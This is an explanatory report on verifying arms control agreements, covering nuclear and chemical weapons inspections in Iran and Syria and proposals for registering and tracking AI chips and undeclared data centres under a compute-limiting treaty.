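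A longer declaration gives inspectors more entries to compare with one another. Suppose a state reports that a workshop has made 1,000 rotors for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and that its only enrichment plant contains 600 of them. Inspectors can ask where the other 400 are. Under the older rules, they might not have known the workshop existed.

The protocol also lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared facilities, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take wipe samples there. According to Scher and colleagues, they may also interview operators on these visits. Mayhew and colleagues add that the protocol simplified the paperwork, for instance by giving inspectors visas for repeated entry. An inspector who has to apply for a visa each time gives the state plenty of warning.

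When a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It must first evaluate the state as a whole and find no indication that anyone has diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The second finding concerns whether the state's declaration is complete. The agency reviews the conclusion every year.

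For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. That was 75 of the 137 states with both agreements, and about two in five of the 182 with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For another 61 states with both agreements, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. Those 61 are not under suspicion, since the evaluation takes years even for countries that few people suspect of building a bomb.

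At the other extreme, some states with very little nuclear material still use an old version of the small quantities protocol. It suspends their duty to send the IAEA a first report on their material, so inspectors have no initial list to test. The IAEA warns that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible annual conclusion about these states.

### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack that had killed hundreds in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. By mid-2014 the declared stock had left the country for destruction, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, had verified its removal.

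The OPCW then set up a team to check whether the declaration was complete. The team found traces of nerve agents in samples from a research site where Syria had declared none. It found Syria's explanations unconvincing, and Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times over the following decade. One amendment added a plant for making the poison ricin. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found chemical markers in the sarin that matched Syria's production method.

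So the inspectors had good reason to believe Syria's declaration was incomplete, and they never certified it. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. But the inspectors could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them controlled the country.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities agreed to cooperate. In May 2026, an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions, related materials and extensive documentation. The munitions included rockets of the type that struck Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News report published by Global Issues. The OPCW disclosed the find in its monthly update of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Any other stockpiles could fall into the wrong hands.

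In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a significant change in circumstances (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September it had confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

Later news comes mainly from SANA, the Syrian state news agency. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that Syria has given the OPCW around 100,000 documents on the old programme. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, commended the country's cooperation on 24 November. A state agency has an obvious interest in reporting that its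 government is cooperating, though the OPCW's confirmation that the bombs were destroyed also suggests that it is.

The weapons had stayed hidden through 11 years of scrutiny under Assad. Syria's new rulers, like de Klerk's government, gain from exposing what their predecessors did. Even with their help, a find on this scale was not announced until May 2026, and nobody yet knows whether it was the last. The documents may help answer that, because inspectors can compare production records with the weapons they have found and those Syria destroyed in 2014.

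### What an AI declaration would list

A declaration about AI would need to cover both hardware and what people do with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that companies and other organisations declare which large computing clusters they own and how they use them. The description of use would include the model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), the training data, the code and the data from running the finished model. The proposed threshold is thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so universities and hobbyists would have little to declare.

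A list of clusters is moderately sensitive, since a rival could use it to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same worry. A description of how the clusters are used is more sensitive, because it would contain nearly everything that an AI company keeps secret. Baker and colleagues therefore want secure computers to check the description and release little more than a verdict on whether the organisation has complied.

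They divide the verifier's task into four parts:

- Check that the organisation really did what it declared.
- Check that what it declared is allowed.
- Check that declared clusters are doing no undeclared work.
- Check that there are no undeclared clusters.

The last two parts are about completeness. A well-informed cheat will choose the weakest part, so if the chance of detection is 90% for three parts and 20% for the fourth, the whole system has roughly a 20% chance of catching them. A cheat could also split a violation across several parts, for example by doing half of a forbidden training run on a hidden cluster and half in a declared data centre, so that each half might be too small to count as a large run. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part at, say, half the amount that matters overall.

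The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare much smaller clusters. Any set of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would hand over a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips.

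Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. This is sensible because the easiest way to explain a missing chip is to say that it broke and was thrown away.

States would also have to report any training run of more than 10^22 operations before starting it, giving the coalition's technical body supervised access to all the code and data and an estimate of the total compute. Runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. The draft combines a ban on unregistered clusters, similar to the INF Treaty's total ban on a class of missiles, with a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors could prove a breach of the ban by finding one unregistered cluster, but to prove a breach of the limit they would have to add up the operations performed by many lawful chips.

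Small clusters matter less because they take longer to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate how long, and they also estimate when states could have clusters of each size on the register:

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Expected on the register by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
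| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Under the timetable, clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer would be registered at about the time when a cluster of their size could first finish a forbidden run. But the draft would also require states to register every covered cluster within 120 days, and the smallest are not expected to be registered until the second year. Many states would probably miss the deadline without meaning to cheat, and inspectors would have trouble telling them from states that meant to cheat.

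The 90-day interval between updates leaves another gap. A state could assemble 1,000 undeclared chips the day after an update, finish a forbidden run in 12 days and scatter the chips long before the next update. Moving registered chips without notice would be a breach, but someone would still have to detect it.

### Cross-checks that could expose an omission

Sales records are the most direct check on a register. Chip designers, distributors and server makers know whom they supplied over the past few years, so a buyer of 5,000 chips who has registered only 3,000 would have to account for the other 2,000. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could check a sample of sales and keep the rest of the records confidential. The method is weaker where smugglers supplied the chips, or where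 the state could pressure its own chipmakers to falsify their records.

Baker and colleagues would also use records from suppliers of other data centre equipment, audits of whether an organisation's spending matches its declarations, and simple plausibility checks. For example, inspectors should probably ask for an explanation if a leading AI company says it used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

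Satellite images and electricity data can show large buildings that are missing from the register. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100 equivalents or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, and give them no role at 100. They rate supply records and whistleblowers as very useful even for clusters as small as 16. These ratings are expert guesses, since nobody has tried to compile such a register or to hide chips from one.

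A hidden cluster could also sit inside a declared data centre, much as Iraq's secret work went on at Tuwaitha. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans, partly by visiting during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

People who work for the state or company may know about an omission that no instrument would detect. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet regularly with the verifier. An engineer who had spent the year installing chips in an undeclared building would immediately notice that it was missing. But a violator can pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could make such teams smaller by automating engineering work, although someone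 would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Avoiding one check may expose a violator to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so the state might have to hire one of these companies, whose staff could reveal the project. If the cross-checks left a serious suspicion about a particular site, Scher and colleagues would allow a challenge inspection.

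The americium in North Korea's plutonium showed when the work had taken place, whether or not anyone wanted a record. None of these checks works quite the same way, and an ordinary chip keeps no comparable trace of the jobs it has run. The closest equivalent in the draft by Scher and colleagues is in the code that states would submit before a monitored training run. Inspectors would compare its methods with a list of approved techniques. A new technique that made training more efficient would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. A state that cheated carefully would keep the new technique out of any run it had to declare.

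## Accounting for an input that is scarce

The inspectors at Yongbyon could not say how much plutonium was missing. Accounting for a scarce input can at least set an upper limit on what a state is hiding:

largest possible hidden amount = highest credible total − amount accounted for

An uncertain total weakens the result considerably. In the earlier example, inspectors had accounted for all but 50,000 of a state's million H100 equivalents. If the true total could be as high as 1.1 million, a secret project could have up to 150,000. Even if inspectors found all of the declared million, up to 100,000 could remain hidden.

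The method also fails if the forbidden activity can be done without the input, or if someone can use a unit for forbidden work after the verifier has counted it. Uranium in a sealed store stays where it is, but a chip in a declared data centre can switch to another job in seconds. Counting chips therefore limits what a state can do outside its declared sites but not what it does inside them.

### A nuclear material balance

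Nuclear inspectors draw up a material balance for one area, such as a plant, over one period, often a year. The operator measures all the plutonium or uranium in the plant at the start, records everything that enters or leaves, and measures what is there at the end. Inspectors re-measure a sample of the items, since a dishonest operator could invent the figures. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

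MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 320 kg should have 480 kg left. If the operator finds only 477 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

Even a plant where nothing has been stolen almost never gets a MUF of zero. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and goes out with the waste, and every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. The MUF can even be negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records show. To judge whether a MUF of 3 kg is a theft or an ordinary error, inspectors need to know the typical size of the error, expressed as a standard deviation, σ.

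Inspectors also need to know how much material would matter. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

In 1990 Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the two figures for a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. His example plant, the size of the one Japan was planning at Rokkasho, handled 800 tonnes of fuel a year, which contain about 7,200 kg of plutonium. If the error is 1% of that, σ is 72 kg.

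Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm have to set the alarm at 1.65σ, or about 118 kg. For a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, the missing amount has to be another 1.65σ above that level:

3.3 × 72 kg ≈ 240 kg

This is about 30 significant quantities. If the state took one significant quantity (8 kg, enough for one bomb), the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if it took nothing. To detect 8 kg reliably, inspectors would need to cut the error from 1% to about 0.03%.

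Inspectors can do better by closing the account more often. A monthly balance would cover 600 kg, so a 1% error would be only 6 kg. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel over a year and leave a σ of about 21 kg. But an instrument that always reads 1% high produces the same error every month, and those errors add up to 72 kg again. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors stationed at the plant, which can show that nobody carried anything out even when the account can't.

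Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how large these discrepancies can be even when nobody suspects theft. In January 2003 Japanese officials said that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected, a gap of about 3%. A few months later they cut the figure to 59 kg, after working out how much had gone into waste or decayed. The remaining gap was still seven significant quantities.

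### What was there before the counting started

A material balance needs an opening figure, which a state that has been making plutonium for decades may not know. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s, of which 2.8 tonnes was unaccounted for. The department attributed this largely to measurement and bookkeeping errors. But 2.8 tonnes is 350 significant quantities, and a rival has no way to confirm that explanation.

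Inspectors can check an opening figure against physical traces of past production. Steve Fetter, an American arms control scholar, called this "nuclear archaeology" in 1993. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium absorbs neutrons. Neutrons also strike the reactor's permanent parts, such as its graphite blocks, and gradually change the mixture of isotopes in the graphite's impurities. Inspectors can sample many points in the core, measure how far the mixture has shifted, and calculate how many neutrons passed through each point over the reactor's life. From that they can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. This estimate is much harder to falsify than a logbook, because a government would have to alter isotopes throughout the core.

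Even a good estimate of this kind is likely to be off by a few per cent. For a small programme that has made 50 kg of plutonium, an error of 2% is 1 kg, which is too little for a bomb. For a superpower that has made 100 tonnes, the same error is 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities. So nuclear archaeology could come close to ruling out a hidden bomb in a small programme, but not in a large one.

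### Iran's uranium since June 2025

To maintain what they call continuity of knowledge, inspectors seal a container once they have measured it and leave a camera running. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, the old measurement still holds, so they do not re-measure every container on every visit.

The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge over much of Iran's uranium in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235 when the attacks began, not far from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it.

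At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, each roughly enough for one bomb. The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified was about a fifth of a significant quantity. When they lost access, the amount in doubt grew to the full 440.9 kg, whether or not anyone had moved any of it.

By June 2026 the IAEA could give no information on the amount, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. It had told Iran in January that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. The IAEA normally aims to check this kind of uranium every month. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities were undamaged in the June 2025 attacks, but that inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant,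 most recently in September 2026.

The agency's latest report, dated 13 November, singles out an enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

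The figures from June 2025 would still cap Iran's stock if it had enriched nothing since. But Iran also had about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 5%, which a working enrichment plant could turn into more highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can't rule that out as long as they can't visit the Isfahan plant. Commercial satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of its most enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

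Iran's refusal doesn't show that it is hiding a weapons programme. A full account of where the uranium is would also give an attacker a list of targets, and Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

If inspectors return to Iran, they can find the uranium and weigh it, but the number of centrifuges is harder to establish. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras in June 2022, and the agency considers it impossible to restore the knowledge it lost of centrifuge production and stocks (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them, but they would have no independent figure for how many it had made.

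### Tags

A verifier can give a unique tag to each missile, chip or other separate object. The political scientist Thomas Garwin and Fetter made the case for this in the late 1980s. If a treaty allowed 100 missiles, each would carry a tag, and the limit would become a ban on untagged missiles. Sighting a single untagged missile could then prove a breach, as sighting any missile can under a total ban.

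If a state has 100 tagged missiles and 20 untagged ones, and inspectors closely examine ten of the 120 at random, they have about an 85% chance of finding at least one without a tag. In practice the state would hide the untagged missiles, so the real chance would be lower. But missiles that must always stay hidden are hard to maintain, and crews can't easily train with them.

A tag must be impossible to copy or to move to another object. One American design used clear plastic containing tiny reflective crystals. The crystals settled in a random pattern that nobody, including the maker, could reproduce, and inspectors could photograph the pattern under light from several angles. The host state also had to be sure that the tag contained no transmitter that would reveal where its missiles were.

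Printed serial numbers don't meet this standard, because people can copy them, as Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress. A better tag for a chip is a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random message, and the chip returns an answer that only the holder of the key could compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of the key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

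### A register of chips

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. They come in whole units, so an honestly kept register should balance exactly, without the allowance that plutonium accounts need for material stuck in pipes. Few factories can make the best chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023.

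Chips also lose importance faster than plutonium does. Plutonium made in 1950 still works in a bomb, but a ten-year-old AI chip is of little use for training a leading model. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, chips made before a register opened would account for half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. States could therefore start with a poor estimate of existing chips and still have a good account of total capacity a few years later, provided they registered every new chip.

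Scher and Thiergart would establish where chips are at one point in time, then monitor them. Inspectors could count the chips that a state reports, or monitor the factories and register each chip as it leaves. Cameras in the data centres or mechanisms on the chips would then provide continuity of knowledge. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because a developer may be able to train a model across many small sites.

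Some rough accounting of chips already exists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by an AI research organisation, cites press reports that one cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued servers containing about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips is material unaccounted for (MUF). Some of these chips may have been in transit or storage, and the allegation that they went to China remains unproven.

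Nuclear inspectors also compare what one plant reports sending with what another reports receiving. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a similar comparison using customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one trading partner in 2024 and 2025, while that partner recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records have many ordinary errors, so the $3.2 billion gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling.

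### Checking where a chip is

A registered chip could still leave its data centre between inspections. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assessed ways to check for this remotely in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report is about American export controls, but an international register would need the same tools. It recommends a system based on "pings", with physical inspections to follow up on leads.

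A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip sends back a reply using its key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the signal had one millisecond to travel each way, so the chip is at most 300 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the practical limit is about 200 km. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied chip smuggling, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials can use this method to rule out that a chip is further away than it should be.

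Like an alibi, this turns a negative claim into a positive one. A chip that replies quickly to a server in Singapore is not in Beijing. Its holder can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up to make it seem nearer.

The method can identify the region a chip is in, but not the building. In published tests, the median error was under 100 km. Accuracy depends on the number of servers and how directly the network connects them to the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. An error of 100 km matters little for a chip that should be in the middle of a large country, but more for one near a border. If a state moved its chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 30 km away, the pings might look the same.

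CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. But the researchers conclude that location checks have significant shortcomings, which they think others have largely overlooked. They expect the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it.

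A chip's failure to reply is especially hard to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off, on a private network or smuggled. CSET's researchers want one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times its ownership changes, so that missing replies are easier to follow up. An arms control agreement could go further and count every chip that does not reply as missing until inspectors had seen it. Nobody would notice that an unregistered chip was missing, because nobody would expect it to reply.

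### How many chips are uncounted now

Without a register, outsiders have to estimate how many chips a country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of Chinese computing power, in H100 equivalents. The last column, calculated from ChinaTalk's figures, divides the top of each range by the bottom.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
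| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

The estimate is most precise for legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales, and least precise for smuggled chips, whose sellers report nothing. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what Chinese AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement is some reassurance, although ChinaTalk expects the figure to be right only to within a factor of ten.

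Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is higher, with a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers started from indictments and press reports, which together allege that nearly 300,000 went missing or were sent to China. They then had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and used a range of 10% to 80%. A share of 80% implies a total of about 375,000, and a share of 10% implies 3 million, before any discount for allegations that turn out to be false.

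Counting only documented cases would give a far smaller figure. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes a search of six months of Chinese government records that turned up 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes. Kondi, an analyst at the research group C4ADS, warns that such findings almost certainly understate the total.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, without naming its source. Epoch AI's page has two figures that fit, its own estimate of 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents. Because Tavenner refers to chips, the first seems more likely to be the source. Epoch AI's 466,000 chips amount to about 660,000 H100 equivalents, because many of them are newer models with around 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The two units are easy to confuse, so a treaty register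 would have to specify which one it used.

These estimates share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI built part of its model on the same work. An error in that work could affect all three. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. When one large smuggling case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

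### What a hidden remainder could do

The timetable by Scher and colleagues implies that one H100 equivalent performs roughly 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, since 16 of them would take two years to reach 10^24. That makes it possible to convert uncounted chips into the largest training run they could complete in a year:

| Assumption | Hidden H100 equivalents | Largest run in a year (operations) |
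|---|---|---|
| A register of 2.8 million is wrong by 1% | 28,000 | 9 × 10^26 |
| China hides all smuggled chips, at Epoch AI's low figure | 290,000 | 9 × 10^27 |
| The same, at Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 2 × 10^28 |
| The same, at Epoch AI's high figure | 1.6 million | 5 × 10^28 |
| China declares 2.8 million and has 4.8 million | 2 million | 6 × 10^28 |

Harack and colleagues thought that one of the largest models needed tens of thousands of chips in 2025. Even the low figure for smuggled chips is several times that number, so today's public estimates can't rule out a secret project at the scale of a leading AI company.

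These figures are probably too high in some respects. They assume that every hidden chip works all year on a single run. ChinaTalk questions how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them. The last row also includes chips in other countries, which those countries would have to register under an agreement. On the other hand, the estimates mostly stop at the end of 2025, and China has acquired more chips since.

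An agreement would give inspectors sales records and access to data centres, so their register of chips might well be accurate to 1%. But 1% of 2.8 million chips is 28,000, and that many could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about ten hours. To be sure that nobody could exceed the limit in a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 32 chips. A register of millions of objects is unlikely to be that complete.

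A higher limit would be much easier to verify by counting chips. If the agreement banned only runs above 10^27 operations, the permissible gap would be about 32,000 chips, or slightly more than 1% of the total. Chip accounting is therefore better at ruling out a secret rival to the largest AI projects than at enforcing a low limit. As training comes to need less compute, the same gap will allow more capable models.

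### Secret chip production

All these calculations take the total as given, but a state that can make its own chips can add to it. This is the main gap in chip accounting, because the register could balance while a factory supplied chips that never appeared in it.

The state might not need a secret factory if it could hide part of a known factory's output. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, conservatively estimated the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon that is cut into many dies, the pieces that become chips. If SMIC hid 500 wafers a month, about 1% of that capacity, and each yielded 40 working dies, it would have 240,000 hidden dies a year. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies and has about 0.77 times the computing power of an H100, by ChinaTalk's figures, so the hidden dies would provide about 92,000 H100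 equivalents a year.

A register of finished chips would also omit any stockpile of unfinished ones. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC despite American restrictions, and SemiAnalysis says a stockpile of foreign-made dies sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. Two million dies would make roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents. A reliable account would therefore have to start with wafers and dies.

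Starting the account at the factory brings back a form of measurement error. Many dies on each wafer don't work, and the share that do, called the yield, varies between factories and improves with practice. If 50 dies in every 100 work but the manager reports 40, a fifth of the good dies are recorded as scrap and left out of the account. Inspectors could test the rejects and watch the factory destroy them, but they would have to be there permanently, as at a reprocessing plant.

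Verifiers could also keep separate accounts of other inputs to chip production. Two South Korean companies and one American company have made most of the specialized fast memory that AI chips use. A few suppliers make the machines that print circuits on wafers, and each machine can process a limited number of wafers an hour. A factory that hid 500 wafers a month would also have to hide the machine time and the memory. However, China is building up its own production of both, and as it learns to make each input itself, foreign suppliers will have fewer records that verifiers can compare.

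## Searching for sites nobody declared

Unregistered chips still have to be housed in a building, where they draw power and give off heat. If a search finds no such building, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect one if it existed. To estimate this probability, the verifier lists the signatures a hidden site would have to give off, estimates the chance of noticing each one, and combines the estimates.

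If the methods are independent, the chance of detection is one minus the chance that they all fail:

D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…

Suppose that satellite images have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, supplier records a 40% chance, and people who work there a 30% chance. If the three methods fail independently, they will all miss the site 21% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). The verifier therefore has a 79% chance of finding it, although no single method has more than a 50% chance.

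Shared blind spots reduce the chance of detection. Suppose one hidden site in five is so closed that all three methods miss it, while each method's average success rate stays the same. The chance of detection then falls to 71%, and adding more methods that fail in the same places cannot raise it above 80%. A verifier who assumes the methods are independent will miss this ceiling and become more overconfident with each method added.

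Most searches happen in stages. Somebody has to identify a suspect site, the state has to let inspectors in, and the inspectors have to recognise what they see. If the chances of these steps succeeding are 60%, 70% and 90%, the verifier gets proof only 38% of the time.

### Satellites and other national technical means

The first American-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear arms, in 1972, relied on each side's own satellites, because Moscow regarded inspections as espionage. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal anything to impede verification. Hiding even a legal object from the satellites could therefore be a breach.

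The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellite images showed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside the Soviet Union and facing across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. It let a group of American congressmen visit in 1987, but did not admit the violation until 1989, through its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The images had established the radar's location and direction, but the dispute over its purpose lasted another six years.

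Later treaties added inspectors but did not send them to look for secret sites. Baker's 2023 review of the main nuclear agreements, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspectors under the INF Treaty, START and its successor New START visited only declared facilities. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and both countries relied on satellites and other intelligence to search for undeclared sites.

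### Wipe samples and short-notice visits

Inspectors who get into a suspect building can look for traces of past work. In environmental sampling, they wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, which picks out individual particles of uranium and measures their isotopes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. A particle with 5% or 60% came from an enrichment plant, regardless of the building's stated purpose.

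These particles are hard to remove. In 2003 the IAEA asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused for months and renovated the building before agreeing. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and that October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material.

Inspectors can find a particle of nuclear material without knowing how it got there. Samples from Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz contained highly enriched uranium, which suggested that Iran had been making material close to weapons grade. Iran replied that the particles had arrived on imported second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA needed two years and comparison samples supplied by Pakistan to conclude, in 2005, that this explained most of the contamination.

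Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to enter another building there with two hours' notice. But the protocol does not let them search the country continuously. It forbids the IAEA from checking a state's additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors generally need a question to resolve before they ask for access. That question often comes from a national intelligence agency. Baker notes that, after tips from other governments about at least some of the locations, inspectors used the protocol to sample three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all three.

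### Why nobody has called a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member may not refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The 1996 test-ban treaty, which is not in force, would instead require 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection, so an accused state with many friends could block one much more easily.

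The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter of the site. The team may therefore have to wait until five days after the state learns of the visit to get in. The state can also cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate over which rooms the team may enter. This arrangement, called managed access, protects secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

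No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and 2025. A state requesting one would have to accuse another publicly, and might have to reveal how it knew where to look. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused state could present the result as proof of innocence, even if five days' warning had made that result likely. A state that is confident another is violating the convention therefore has good reason not to request an inspection if it doubts the inspectors would find the evidence.

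Governments also had less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in Britain rather than demand an inspection in Russia. In Syria, the OPCW worked through special teams that the Syrian government had agreed to admit. The IAEA has also been reluctant to use special inspections, and never demanded one in Syria, although Syria refused it access to several suspect places.

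The OPCW holds practice challenge inspections, so these inspections may deter some violations. But each year without a request probably makes the first request a more serious step. If an AI treaty depended on them, its drafters could avoid this problem by requiring a few inspections every year, some chosen at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

### How long known sites stayed hidden

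| Site | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | about 1980 | 1983 | about 3 years | American satellite images |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2000 | 2002 | about 2 years | An Iranian opposition group |
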